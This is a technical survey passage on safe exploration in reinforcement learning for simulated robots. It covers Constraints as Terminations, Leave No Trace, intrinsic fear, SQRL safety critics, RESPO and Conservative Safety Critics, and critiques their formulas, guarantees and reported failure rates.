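Ending an episode at any constraint violation can stop the agent from learning at all when there are many constraints. *Constraints as Terminations* (CaT; Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) trained a four-legged robot with more than 60 constraint terms on collisions, torques, joint speeds and walking style. An untrained robot always violates some of them, so under this rule its reward would end at every step, leaving it nothing to learn from.

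CaT instead ends the future reward with a probability δ that grows with the violation:

δ = maxᵢ pᵢ · min(1, cᵢ/mᵢ)

Here cᵢ is the amount by which the robot exceeds constraint i (zero if it does not), mᵢ is a running average of the largest recent violations, and pᵢ is the highest probability the designer allows for that constraint. The algorithm multiplies the current reward and the value of everything afterwards by 1 − δ. The simulated robot continues without a reset, so it can learn how to recover from a violation. The reward must not be negative, or violations would again increase the robot's return.

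For collisions and hard foot impacts, Chane-Sane and colleagues set pᵢ to 1. For the other constraints, they raised it from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. They compared the final policies on flat ground in simulation, using four seeds. CaT received a reward of 683 and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. A method with separate critics for the constraints received 593 and exceeded the limit 8% of the time. Ending the reward at any violation, as Sun and colleagues do, gave a reward of 0, and so did CaT with every pᵢ set to 1. On a real robot, the CaT policy completed 79% of attempts at stairs, a slope and a platform, and again exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. All training was in simulation, so these results do not show how often a robot would damage itself while learning.

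Chane-Sane and colleagues do not prove that CaT has the same solution as the constrained problem, and in general it does not. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) points out that the best policy keeps violating a constraint whenever the extra reward exceeds the expected loss from termination. If pᵢ is 0.25 and the violation is 4% of mᵢ, then δ is 0.01. With 100 units of future reward at stake, the expected loss is about 1 unit, so the best policy violates the constraint whenever doing so gains more than that. The penalty for a violation of a given size rises as the robot improves, because mᵢ shrinks along with the violations. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026), which uses CaT to train the capture of tumbling objects, gives this as one reason the signal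 stays informative.

*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) develops the idea for off-policy algorithms. It multiplies the value of future reward by exp(−λ · total violation) at each step, again without resetting the simulator. At λ = 0.1, a violation of 1 reduces all later reward by about 10%. A robot that commits such a violation at every step has an effective discount factor of 0.896 instead of 0.99. If it earns a reward of 1 per step, its total discounted reward drops from 100 to about 10. The designer still has to choose λ, much as they would choose a fixed penalty. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) raises a related objection that CaT and earlier constrained methods still require someone to tune by hand the weights that balance the task objectives.

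### Leave No Trace

So far, a reset has only reduced the agent's reward. With a real robot, someone also has to pick the machine up, carry it back and perhaps repair it. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) reduces the number of these manual, or "hard", resets by training the agent to undo what it has done. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) used an earlier form of this idea. It first computes the best policy for returning, then explores under the constraint that a return remains possible. This requires exact planning in a small environment, whereas Leave No Trace learns everything from experience.

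The agent has two policies. The forward policy attempts the task and receives the usual task reward. The reset policy tries to return the robot to its starting condition, and its reward is high in states that resemble the start, such as standing upright near the origin. The two policies alternate. Both learn off-policy and can share their data. The method assumes that the robot can return to the start from at least one of the states with the highest task reward.

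The reset policy's critic also decides when to stop the forward policy. Before the robot carries out an action a in state s, the algorithm checks whether

Q_reset(s, a) ≥ Q_min

If an action's Q_reset value is too low, the reset policy takes control instead of letting the robot take the action, which is called an early abort. If the reset reward is 1 for a successful return and 0 otherwise, Q_reset is the probability of returning (ignoring discounting), so the algorithm blocks actions that make a return too unlikely. As the reset policy learns to return from more places, the forward policy may go further.

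In the tests on simulated robots, the threshold was a Q-value, not a probability. Eysenbach and colleagues scaled the reset reward to between 0 and 1 per step and used a discount factor of 0.99, which gives Q-values between 0 and 100. Their usual threshold of 10 corresponds, for example, to a robot that receives no reward for 229 steps and then stays in the starting condition permanently. A designer therefore cannot tell from the threshold what failure rate to expect.

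If the reset policy fails to return the robot in N consecutive attempts, the algorithm triggers a hard reset. A higher N avoids unnecessary hard resets but wastes more time when the robot really is stuck.

### The ensemble of critics

A single network can be badly wrong about states the robot has never visited, where an abort matters most. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore train an ensemble, usually of 20 critics with different random starting parameters. The critics' estimates tend to be similar where there is plenty of data and to differ elsewhere. Under an optimistic rule, the robot aborts only if all the estimates are below Q_min. Under a realist rule, it aborts if their average is below Q_min, and under a pessimistic rule, if any of them is. Bharadhwaj and colleagues later used an ensemble of this kind as a baseline for their own critic.

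In a small grid world, only the optimistic rule explored well, and the other two failed to solve the task at high thresholds. In the robot tasks, the choice of rule made little difference, and the number of critics mattered more. When a robot arm had to push a puck to a target, an agent with one critic failed to learn and still needed many hard resets. With more than one critic, larger ensembles slightly reduced the number of hard resets without affecting the reward.

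### How far hard resets fell

The main comparison was with ordinary training that has a hard reset after every episode. On the pushing task, Leave No Trace learned somewhat more slowly but reached the same reward with half as many hard resets. On a task where a half-cheetah ran along a cliff, Leave No Trace needed about a tenth as many hard resets and reached a much higher reward, because the robot spent less time stuck at the bottom.

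These reductions overstate the gain in safety. The baseline receives a hard reset even after an episode without problems, so a reset policy would reduce the number of hard resets even in a harmless task. Allowing more reset attempts (a higher N) can also reduce that number without preventing any falls. In the pushing task, one reset attempt led to 64% fewer hard resets than the baseline, and four attempts cut the number by a further factor of 2.5 while lowering the reward by less than 25%. Some of that second reduction may only reflect the robot making more attempts before it received a hard reset.

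Varying only the abort threshold is a better test of whether early aborts prevent hard resets. In the grid world, raising Q_min from 0 to 0.4 cut hard resets by 78% without lengthening training. On the pushing task, raising it to 80 cut them by 33% with nearly the same reward. Lower thresholds also led to more hard resets on the cliff task. These results support the claim that the critic detects many irreversible actions in advance. However, the robot experiments used five seeds, and Eysenbach and colleagues report the median over only the seeds that solved the task.

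Early aborts can also make a hard task learnable. In one test, the forward policy pulled a peg out of a hole and the reset policy put it back. At first, aborts happened when the peg was barely out. As the reset policy improved, they happened further from the hole, so insertion grew harder gradually. An agent that practised only insertion, starting from outside the hole, never learned it.

Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that their agent, too, has to experience danger before it can learn to avoid it. They ran all their experiments in simulation, where the program can check directly whether the robot is back at the start. They also treat all hard resets as equally bad, although breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block off the table.

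Being able to return also differs from being safe. If the reset reward measures only the position of the robot's arm, the arm can break a glass and still return perfectly, so the critic would not block that action. But it does block harmless actions that cannot be undone. In one of the grid worlds, it kept the agent out of a goal square that counted as a success, because the agent could not get back from it. A critic has to learn from the failure signal to predict breakage or falls directly.

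## SQRL: a safety critic trained before the real task

Learning a failure probability directly predates deep reinforcement learning. In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011, first published in a journal in 2005), Geibel and Wysotzki treated the probability of failure as a second value function alongside the usual one. SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning) trains a neural network to estimate a discounted version of this probability in a setting where failures do little harm. It then uses the network to block risky actions while the robot learns its real task.

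### Two forerunners

Geibel and Wysotzki give the example of a chemical plant that may explode if the temperature gets too high. The reward is the plant's yield, and they think it inappropriate to express an explosion that endangers people as lost yield. They therefore define the risk of a state separately:

ρ(s) = P(the episode reaches an error state, starting from s)

Because error states end the episode, this risk is an expected cost that the agent can learn with a variant of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that updates its estimates after every step.

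To find a good policy with a risk below a limit ω, the agent maximises ξ·V(s) − ρ(s), where ξ is the weight on reward. It starts with ξ = 0, so it first learns the safest policy it can find, which also shows whether any policy meets the limit. It then raises ξ step by step until the risk in some state exceeds ω. By contrast, the Lagrangian algorithm of Paternain and colleagues starts with reward alone and adds a weight on safety later.

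Geibel and Wysotzki tested their algorithm on a grid of 36 squares, 11 of them error states, where each move had a 21% chance of going in a wrong direction. They limited the probability of reaching an error state to 13%. The safest policy met this limit from all the other 25 squares. The policy with the highest value exceeded it from two squares, and its average value was only 0.46, compared with 0.442 for the safest policy. The algorithm stopped at ξ = 0.64, with a policy between these two that met the limit from all 25 squares.

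In this test, the agent discounted reward but not risk, and Geibel and Wysotzki warn that learning may then oscillate. They propose learning with a discounted risk, which is never higher than the real risk. The agent also keeps an undiscounted estimate and checks that one against the limit, so that discounting doesn't hide late failures. On the grid, this version found the same policy. SQRL also discounts risk but has no second estimate, which affects its guarantee.

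Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, studied a different problem, agents forgetting about danger. A deep Q-network (DQN) learns from a buffer of past experience. Once the agent avoids failures, they make up a shrinking share of its training data, and later updates can erase what the network learned about them. In one toy task, a player earned more reward the higher it stood on a hill, but fell off if it went too far. The DQN learned to stop in time, then gradually went back to always moving uphill. A large negative reward for falling no longer helps once the buffer contains no falls.

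Their remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second network F that predicts whether a failure will follow within k steps. After each failure, the last k states go into a separate buffer of danger states, and safe states go into another. F trains on equal numbers from both, so it keeps seeing danger states even when failures have become rare. Its output reduces the target from which the agent learns:

target = r + max Q(s′, a′) − λ·F(s′)

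Because of the equal sampling, F's output is not a true probability. If 1% of visited states are danger states, F would give about 84% for a state with a 5% chance of failure within k steps. This output can serve as a penalty, but a designer cannot compare it with a limit on the failure probability.

The choice of k also matters. When an agent had to balance a pole on a cart, a network with a short horizon sometimes detected danger only in the last five steps before failure, when it was too late to recover, so Lipton and colleagues used k = 20. Agents with intrinsic fear did far better than plain DQNs on both toy tasks, and on the hill they eventually stopped falling. In the Atari games Asteroids and Seaquest, the agent with intrinsic fear scored more than the plain DQN. It also lost fewer lives in Asteroids, but in Seaquest it lost them at about the same rate. Lipton and colleagues suspect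 that it accepted failures in exchange for reward, which is possible because the penalty has a fixed size.

They also prove that the penalty lowers average reward per step by at most λε, where rewards lie between 0 and 1 and ε is the probability that the best policy is in a danger state. They used λ = 40 on the hill. Even if the best policy were in danger only 1% of the time, the bound would allow a loss of 0.4, so it guarantees little in settings like that one.

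### The safety critic's equation

Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) observe in *Learning to be Safe* that failures are easier to recognise than to specify in advance. For example, a program can tell that a robot has fallen, but it is hard to list the joint angles and speeds that lead to a fall. SQRL therefore needs only a 0/1 failure signal, written I(s) for state s, and a pre-training environment where failures are tolerable, such as a simulator or a slower version of the task.

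The safety critic estimates the discounted probability of failure after action a in state s:

Q_safe(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ_safe · E[ Q_safe(s′, a′) ]

If the robot has already failed, the first term is 1 and the second is 0. Otherwise, the value is the safety discount γ_safe times the average value at the next step. The critic is a neural network that learns by reducing the squared difference between the two sides of the equation. As in ordinary Q-learning, a slowly updated copy of the network supplies the value for the next step, which stabilizes training. Unlike the fear model, the critic has no fixed horizon. Information about a fall spreads backwards from each state to the states before it.

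A failure that is certain to happen k steps ahead has a value of γ_safe to the power k. Srinivasan and colleagues used a safety discount of 0.7 by default and 0.65 in their navigation task. With a discount of 0.65, an action that makes the robot fall at the next step scores 0.65, and one that makes a fall certain in six steps scores 0.075.

### Pre-training and action masking

The probability of a later fall depends on what the robot does next, so the critic has to assume some policy. Early in training the policy is nearly random. If the critic learned from all past data, even a careful step could look dangerous because a reckless one often followed it. In theory, SQRL avoids this by predicting the failures of a policy that already obeys the critic. This policy is the ordinary one with its risky actions removed:

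π̄(a|s) is proportional to π(a|s) if Q_safe(s, a) ≤ ε, and 0 otherwise

Here ε is the safety threshold, 0.1 by default. Removing actions in this way is called action masking, and the mask is a learned counterpart of the preemptive shield. Suppose the policy would choose among four actions with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and the critic scores them 0.15, 0.08, 0.04 and 0.02. The mask removes the first action, because its score is above 0.1, and rescales the other probabilities to 50%, 33% and 17%.

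A robot's torques can take infinitely many values, so the program cannot check them all. It samples actions from the policy, discards those whose predicted risk is above the threshold and picks one of the rest, favouring those with higher probability under the policy. If every sampled action is above the threshold, the robot takes the one with the lowest predicted risk. According to Srinivasan and colleagues, such actions typically stabilise the robot but limit the reward it can collect in the rest of the episode. Because of this fallback, the threshold is not a strict limit, and a robot in a bad enough position may take an action with a high predicted risk.

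During pre-training, the policy learns a simpler version of the task with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that rewards the agent for varying its actions as well as for doing the task. The variety exposes the critic to more kinds of failure. SQRL keeps a large buffer of experience for the policy and a smaller one for the safety critic. The smaller buffer holds complete episodes from the latest masked policy. In these episodes, SQRL prefers actions whose predicted risk is just below the threshold, because errors there would change which actions the mask allows.

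### Fine-tuning with a fixed critic

In the second phase, fine-tuning, the robot learns the real task, starting from the pre-trained policy. The mask applies to every action. The policy also has a new objective (written here in simplified form):

maximise E[ r(s, a) + α · entropy + ν · (ε − Q_safe(s, a)) ]

The entropy term is SAC's reward for varied actions. The last term is a Lagrangian penalty on predicted risk, with multiplier ν and limit ε. The mask alone would stop the robot from taking risky actions, but the policy might keep proposing them. The penalty trains the policy to propose actions the mask allows.

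This multiplier responds to the critic's prediction rather than to measured cost, so it can rise before the robot has fallen in the new task. The published algorithm no longer updates the critic during this phase. In a separate test on a simulated four-legged robot, Srinivasan and colleagues found that continuing to train the critic brought significantly more task reward, which they attribute to correcting an overly pessimistic critic.

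### The early reset inside SQRL

In both phases, SQRL ends the episode when the robot fails. This acts as an implicit penalty, even though SQRL subtracts nothing from the task reward. The four-legged robot receives about 0.4 per step at its target speed, so if it falls at step 100 of a 500-step episode, it loses up to 160 units of undiscounted reward. Geibel and Wysotzki had already described the end of the episode as an implicit punishment in their grid world.

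Because of this effect, Srinivasan and colleagues interpret each sharp drop in return during pre-training as a sign of one or more early resets after unsafe behaviour. They attribute the large drops in plain SAC's return mainly to new policies, some of which fail early. This is plausible in tasks where each step earns a positive reward. However, a robot that stays upright but walks badly also has a low return, so the failure counts are better evidence of safety than the drops.

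Reward and safety are not independent measurements here, because a robot that falls less often has longer episodes and collects more reward, even if it does not walk any better. Plain SAC has the same early resets, so the resets do not explain why SQRL fell less often in the experiments.

### The guarantee and its assumptions

Srinivasan and colleagues state a theorem that every policy during fine-tuning has a discounted failure probability of at most ε. It rests on four assumptions, which they make for the analysis and not for the experiments:

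1. The critic's estimate is exact for every state and action it has experienced.
2. If an action can lead directly to a failure, it does so with a probability above ε.
3. The pre-training data cover every state and action that occurs during fine-tuning.
4. Every safe state has an action that can lead to another safe state.

The second assumption rules out small risks. At a threshold of 0.1, an action's chance of causing an immediate fall must be either zero or above 10%, so it cannot be 5%. But as a real robot leans further forward, random disturbances make a fall gradually more likely, so at some angle the probability is 5%. The assumption also changes the meaning of the threshold. If the mask removed every action that could lead directly to a failure, the robot would never fail, and ε would not be a tolerated level of risk.

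Even with this assumption, the proof has a gap, because it requires the critic's score for a dangerous action to exceed ε, but the score is reduced by the safety discount, γ_safe. At γ_safe = 0.65, an action with a 12% chance of immediate failure and no later risk scores 0.65 × 0.12 = 0.078, so the mask allows it. The proof would need a minimum failure probability of ε/γ_safe, or about 15%.

The assumption about safe actions is too weak as written, because an action with a 90% chance of a fall also "can lead" to a safe state. If every action were that risky, none would pass the mask. The appendix gives the condition the method needs, which is that the policy can always choose some action with a score below the threshold.

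The proof assumes that each new policy is masked by a critic that predicts that same policy's failures, but the algorithm keeps the critic from pre-training. Suppose the pre-trained robot never falls, and a new way of leaning carries a 5% risk of falling each time. The old critic's score assumes that the robot leans once and then returns to its pre-trained behaviour, so even without discounting it would be only 0.05. A new policy that leans at every step passes the mask every time, and its total risk of falling grows with each step. The probabilistic shield of Jansen and colleagues has the same weakness when it assumes safe behaviour after each action. The physics may also change between tasks. In one experiment the feet had 25% more friction during fine-tuning, so even an exact critic for the old environment could be wrong about the new one.

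The implementation also departs from the theory by sampling the next action in the critic's target from the unmasked policy instead of the masked one. Srinivasan and colleagues explain that the critic is too pessimistic at the start of training and would otherwise reject most safe actions. An unmasked policy usually takes more risks than a masked one, so this change probably raises the critic's estimates of failure probability and makes the robot more cautious. Still, the critic is not trained to predict the failures of the masked policy, which are the ones the theorem concerns.

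### What the safety discount hides

Suppose a robot has a 5% chance of failing at each step whatever it does. With q for the critic's score, the equation becomes

q = γ_safe · (0.05 + 0.95·q)

At γ_safe = 0.65, the solution is 0.0325/0.3825, or about 0.085. This is below the threshold of 0.1, so the mask allows the action at every step. But an episode in the navigation task lasts 30 steps, and the probability of getting through all of them without failing is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. The robot therefore fails in about 79% of episodes, even though every action scores below the threshold.

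The theorem does not cover this case because 5% is below the minimum failure probability it assumes. But the example uses the discount and threshold from the experiments, and its critic is exact. The table shows how the result depends on the discount when a constant risk continues indefinitely.

| Safety discount | Score of a 5% risk per step | Highest risk per step allowed at a threshold of 0.1 | Failures in 30 steps at that risk |
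|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.085 | 6.0% | 84% |
| 0.7 | 0.104 | 4.8% | 77% |
| 0.9 | 0.31 | 1.2% | 31% |
| 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.11% | 3% |

To keep the discount at 0.65 and have at most 10% of 30-step episodes fail, a designer would have to lower the threshold to about 0.0065 for this kind of risk. A neural network would have to estimate the risk very accurately for such a small threshold to be useful.

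A low discount does less harm if the robot can recover late. The program checks the mask at every step, so the critic's score only has to rise while there is still time to react. If a robot can always recover from a stumble within three steps, it doesn't matter that a fall ten steps away barely affects the score. A low discount fails when a small risk recurs at every step, or when the mistake comes long before the fall. At a discount of 0.7, an action that makes a fall certain in seven steps scores 0.082 and passes the mask. By the time the scores exceed the threshold, every action may lead to the fall.

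### An estimate without the discount

Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, do not discuss SQRL, but they define a failure probability without this distortion. Their function φ(s) is the probability that a policy starting from s enters an unsafe state at least once. It satisfies

φ(s) = max{ I(s), E[ φ(s′) ] }

The value φ is 1 if s is unsafe, and otherwise it is the average of φ over the next states. For the robot with a 5% risk per step and 30 steps to go, this correctly gives 79%. The equation is the same as the safety critic's with a discount of 1, except that φ depends only on the state.

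Without a discount, φ is hard to learn. If episodes never end, a function that equals 1 in every state also satisfies the equation, even for a robot that never fails. Any discount below 1 removes this false solution and guarantees that repeated updates converge to a single answer. RESPO, the algorithm of Ganai and colleagues, therefore multiplies φ(s′) by a discount, set to 0.99 in the experiments. For the same robot, this gives about 0.70, which is nine percentage points too low, compared with seventy for SQRL's score of 0.085.

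RESPO doesn't mask actions. It uses the estimate p(s) to decide what the policy should aim for in each state:

maximise V(s) · (1 − p(s)) − V_C(s) · p(s)

V_C is the expected discounted cost of violations, and p(s) is meant to be the failure probability of the safest possible policy. The agent concentrates on reducing violations in states where even that policy would probably fail, and pursues reward where it would probably succeed, with a Lagrange multiplier that pushes the expected cost towards zero. Ganai and colleagues prove convergence to a locally optimal policy in finite environments if the critics learn fastest, followed by the policy, then p, and finally the multiplier. When p learned ten times faster than intended, the reward fell by about half, which they attribute to p tracking the current policy instead of the safest one.

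In six simulated environments with five seeds each, RESPO generally earned the most reward of the safety methods while keeping its violations low. In one task another method earned slightly more reward but had over three times as many violations. On a half-cheetah, RESPO's violations reached zero. Ganai and colleagues leave the problem of limiting violations during training to future work. Their method defines the failure probability better, but their results do not show whether masking with it would make learning safer.

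### How often SQRL failed during fine-tuning

Srinivasan and colleagues tested SQRL in three simulated domains. In the navigation task, an agent with noisy movements had to reach a goal by crossing a narrow bridge between two lava pits or taking a longer way round. In the second domain, the four-legged Minitaur robot learned to run at 0.4 metres per second after pre-training at 0.3. A fall counted as a failure. A variant of this task kept the speed and increased the friction. In the third domain, a robot hand with 24 degrees of freedom had to rotate a cube without dropping it. Pre-training covered quarter turns, and the real task added an eighth of a turn.

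They compared SQRL with five methods, all of which had the same two phases:

- SAC without a safety critic.
- Worst-case policy gradients (WCPG), which learns a distribution of returns and optimises the bad outcomes.
- Ensemble SAC, which takes a cautious estimate from ten critics, an idea borrowed from Leave No Trace.
- CPO, with its limit on the average cost.
- A risk-sensitive method after Geibel and Wysotzki, which starts from SQRL's pre-trained policy and subtracts the critic's risk estimate, scaled by a multiplier.

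In the navigation task, every method learned a good policy, but only SQRL was safe while learning, with a failure rate of about 1%. On the faster Minitaur task, the robot fell about 5% of the time with SQRL and about three times as often with SAC. On the cube task, SQRL had the fewest drops, but SAC performed better. Srinivasan and colleagues conclude that the critic can be too cautious on this task.

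The standard fine-tuning phase has 500,000 steps, which is at least 1,000 episodes for the Minitaur. If these rates refer to episodes, a 5% rate means at least 50 falls, compared with about 150 for SAC. That is a large reduction, but 50 falls is still a lot for a real robot, and the count excludes the falls in pre-training.

The observed rates are far below the 79% in the worked example, even though the navigation task used the same discount and threshold. This is probably because the danger in these tasks is mostly avoidable. An agent that stays away from the lava does not face a constant risk at every step. The low rates therefore support masking as practical for such tasks, but they do not confirm that the threshold limits the failure probability. The Minitaur's 5% is below the threshold of 0.1, but this is weak evidence for such a limit because the threshold applies to a discounted score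 for single actions, not to whole episodes.

A separate test in the navigation task varied the threshold, with more noise in the agent's movements. Over multiple trials, the agent consistently took the long way round at a threshold of 0.05 and went straight between the pits at 0.2. A designer can therefore use the threshold to control how much risk the agent takes, but has to find the right value by trial. Srinivasan and colleagues tuned both the threshold and the safety discount during pre-training, because trying out values on the real task would cause failures.

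SQRL also learned more steadily than SAC on the Minitaur and reached a higher speed. In another test, the robot learned safely while the simulator randomised its foot friction and the mass of its body and legs. Srinivasan and colleagues take this as a sign that a critic trained in simulation might work on a real robot, but they ran all their experiments in simulation.

The SQRL paper names one other open problem, which is how the critic handles states and actions unlike those in its training data. On the cube, its mistakes seem to have been overly cautious, which only reduced reward. If it instead rated a dangerous action as safe, the mask would let that action through. Because the published algorithm does not update the critic during fine-tuning, the resulting fall would not correct the estimate, and the robot could repeat the mistake.

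## Conservative Safety Critics: overestimating the risk on purpose

Conservative Safety Critics (CSC), a method from Bharadhwaj and colleagues, skips SQRL's pre-training phase and trains the critic during the real task. The critic therefore has little data on failures at first and may underestimate the risk of actions the robot has rarely tried. To compensate, CSC deliberately raises the critic's risk estimates.

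### Why critics underrate risk

An agent that picks actions for their low estimated risk tends to pick ones whose risk the critic underestimates, so random errors do not cancel out. Suppose 100 actions all have a 5% risk of failure and the critic's errors are independent, with a standard deviation of two percentage points. The lowest of the 100 estimates is then about 0% on average, so the action that looks safest appears to have no risk. The critic also learns from its own estimates through the Bellman equation, which spreads the error to earlier states.

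In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared the cost critics' estimates in CPO and the PID Lagrangian method with the average discounted cost over 1,000 episodes of the current policy. Both methods' estimates were consistently too low during training, which Gao and colleagues consider a key cause of constraint violations.

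### Reversing conservative Q-learning

CSC borrows its remedy from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot try anything out. An ordinary critic there tends to overrate the reward of actions missing from the data, and the policy then seeks out exactly those actions. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a term to the critic's training loss that lowers the values of actions the policy would choose and raises the values of actions in the data. A safety critic predicts failure instead of reward, so a cautious estimate is a high one, and Bharadhwaj and colleagues reverse the sign:

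loss = α · ( E[ Q_C(s, a_data) ] − E[ Q_C(s, a_π) ] ) + ½ · E[ (Q_C(s, a_data) − target)² ]

Here Q_C is the safety critic, a_data is an action from the stored experience, and a_π is an action sampled from the current policy in the same state. The last term is the usual Bellman error. The weight α sets how strongly training raises the critic's estimates for the policy's actions.

If the critic could store a separate value for every state and action, the minimum of this loss would be

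Q_C(s, a) = target + α · ( π(a|s)/β(a|s) − 1 )

where β(a|s) is the share of action a in the data for state s. Suppose 20% of the stored steps from some state are long strides and 80% are short ones, and the policy now chooses each half the time. With α = 0.5, the value in the experiments, the estimate for a long stride rises by 0.5 × (0.5/0.2 − 1) = 0.75, and the estimate for a short stride falls by about 0.19. Averaged over the policy's choices, the estimate rises by 0.28. A real network changes less neatly, because its parameters affect many actions at once and the program caps Q_C at 1.

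Under this formula, the average shift is never negative, but it is zero if the policy chooses actions in the same proportions as the data. The estimate for a single action can also end up too low, as it does for the short stride. Kumar and colleagues prove that their two-part term bounds the policy's average value but not the value of each action. They also give a simpler version, without the data term, that does bound the value of each action. CSC uses the two-part term but checks actions one at a time, so the bound on the average does not apply to those checks.

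Bharadhwaj and colleagues tried α = 0.05, 0.5 and 5 and found nearly the same performance. This makes the method easy to tune, but if deliberate overestimation were the main reason for CSC's low failure counts, a hundredfold change in its strength should have made a visible difference. The three values did not include zero, which would have switched the overestimation term off.

### Choosing an action and updating the policy

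Before each step, the agent samples an action from the policy and carries it out if Q_C(s, a) is at or below a threshold ε. Otherwise it samples again, up to 100 times. If no sampled action passes, the agent takes the one with the lowest predicted risk, as in SQRL.

The paper gives two descriptions of what happens when an action passes the threshold. In the algorithm listing, the robot takes the first action that passes, but in the text it takes the passing action with the lowest predicted risk. Under the second description, the threshold would make no difference, because the passing action with the lowest estimate also has the lowest estimate of all the actions. Random errors also do the most harm when the robot picks the minimum of up to 100 estimates, as in the example above.

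The policy update closely resembles CPO's. It limits the KL divergence to δ = 0.01 and the predicted failure probability to χ, which the designer sets. The prediction uses the critic's raised estimates in place of the true cost advantage. CSC adjusts the weight on cost gradually, as Lagrangian methods do. The appendix prints the update for this weight with the sign reversed, presumably by mistake. As printed, the penalty would fall when predicted failures exceed the limit. If 20 attempts at shortening the step fail to satisfy the KL limit, the algorithm keeps the old policy.

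### A threshold that moves with the failure rate

SQRL's threshold is a constant that the designer tunes. CSC calculates a new one before each round of episodes:

ε = (1 − γ) · (χ − V)

V is the share of episodes that ended in failure in the previous round. With γ = 0.99, a limit of χ = 0.03 and V = 0.02, the threshold is (1 − 0.99) × (0.03 − 0.02) = 0.0001.

The formula comes from the identity behind CPO. An action's cost advantage never exceeds its risk, so if every action has a risk of at most ε, the advantages add up to at most ε/(1 − γ) = χ − V over a long episode. Adding this to the old failure rate V gives a predicted failure rate of at most χ.

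The resulting thresholds are extremely strict, with ε only 0.0003 even after a round without failures. If a policy fails in 2% of its 500-step episodes and the danger is spread evenly over the steps, an exact critic would give a typical action a discounted risk of about 0.004, which is 40 times the threshold of 0.0001. If the danger is concentrated in a few places, actions elsewhere may pass, but only if the network's estimates are accurate enough to separate 0.0001 from 0.001 while the conservative term pushes them up.

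When V exceeds χ, the threshold is negative and no probability can be below it, so the fallback chooses every action. This can easily happen by chance, since a single failure in a round of 30 episodes puts the measured rate above a 3% limit. The algorithm also starts with V equal to χ, so the threshold in the first round is zero. In practice, CSC probably often just takes the least risky of 100 sampled actions.

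### The bound on each update

Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove three theorems. The first bounds the failure probability after each policy update, with high probability:

P(failure) ≤ χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) · γ · ε_C/(1 − γ)²

The sampling error ζ shrinks with more samples. Δ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates the advantage of the policy's actions. The last term, CPO's trust-region term, is about 1,400·ε_C at these settings, where ε_C is the largest average cost advantage in any state.

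The new element, Δ, lowers the bound. At δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, Δ must be at least 14 times ε_C to cancel the trust-region term. Bharadhwaj and colleagues note that ε_C is unknown before the update and use its worst case, 2, which requires a Δ above 28. But the estimated and true advantages are both differences between probabilities, so they lie between −1 and 1, and Δ cannot exceed 2. No choice of α can therefore meet the worst-case condition. The bound could still be useful if ε_C were very small, but so could CPO's.

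The proof also has a gap in how it uses Δ. The main text defines Δ for the old policy's actions, whose estimated risk the critic's training pushes up. But the proof applies Δ to the new policy, which the algorithm chooses after training the critic and which tends towards actions with low estimated risk.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge another problem that a large Δ would cause. If the critic overestimates risk heavily, no action passes the threshold, and an algorithm that resampled until one did would run forever. The cap of 100 attempts prevents this, but the proof assumes that every executed action passes. Bharadhwaj and colleagues therefore write that the guarantee fails early in training, while the critic is inaccurate, but say their experiments show that it holds for most of the remaining training.

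### Convergence and total failures

The second theorem concerns the task. After T updates, the gap between the policy's reward and the best reward is at most the sum of two terms that shrink in proportion to 1/T, as in ordinary policy-gradient learning, and an extra term for the safety constraint:

K · (average multiplier so far)/η

Here η is the learning rate, and K can be as large as about 5,600 at the settings above. Bharadhwaj and colleagues argue that safety barely slows learning because the multiplier strictly decreases and its sum therefore stays bounded. But a decreasing multiplier can level off at a positive number, such as 2, in which case the extra term never disappears. When safety and reward conflict, the multiplier has to stay positive to keep the policy within the limit. The theorem therefore shows convergence at the ordinary rate only where the constraint eventually stops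 mattering.

The third theorem is the only one about the total number of failures. It shows that if the limit χ shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, the total after T steps grows in proportion to √(|S||A|T), where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. For example, a limit of 0.3/√t is 3% at episode 100 and 0.3% at episode 10,000. A robot that failed at exactly this rate would fail about 60 times in 10,000 episodes, compared with 300 times under a fixed limit of 3%.

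The saving in that example comes from the shrinking limit, but the experiments used fixed limits. The proof also drops the trust-region term on the assumption that Δ cancels it. The factor |S||A| makes the bound weaker still for robots. If a robot has 10^12 combinations of state and action and trains for a million steps, √(|S||A|T) is 10^9, a thousand times the number of steps. A sublinear total means that the failure rate tends to zero, but failures may never stop, although Bharadhwaj and colleagues describe the result as fast convergence to a policy with no failures.

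### Failures in five simulated environments

The experiments used one-bit failure signals and episodes of up to 500 steps.

| Agent | Task | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Point agent | reach a goal in a maze with traps | 25 steps spent in traps |
| Car | reach a goal in a similar maze | health counter runs out in traps |
| Robot arm | push an upright block to a goal | the block topples |
| Robot arm | push a block to a goal | the block's centre leaves a 15 × 35 cm area |
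| Laikago, a four-legged robot | walk as fast as possible | the robot falls |

Learning to walk from scratch was too hard, so every method on the Laikago started from a controller that could already stand still. Bharadhwaj and colleagues compared CSC with CPO, unconstrained TRPO, and TRPO plus a penalty of 10 for each failure. A fourth baseline replaced the conservative critic with 20 critics in the style of Leave No Trace. They ran four seeds. They give the limit as χ = 0.03 in the main comparison but as 0.05 in an appendix caption.

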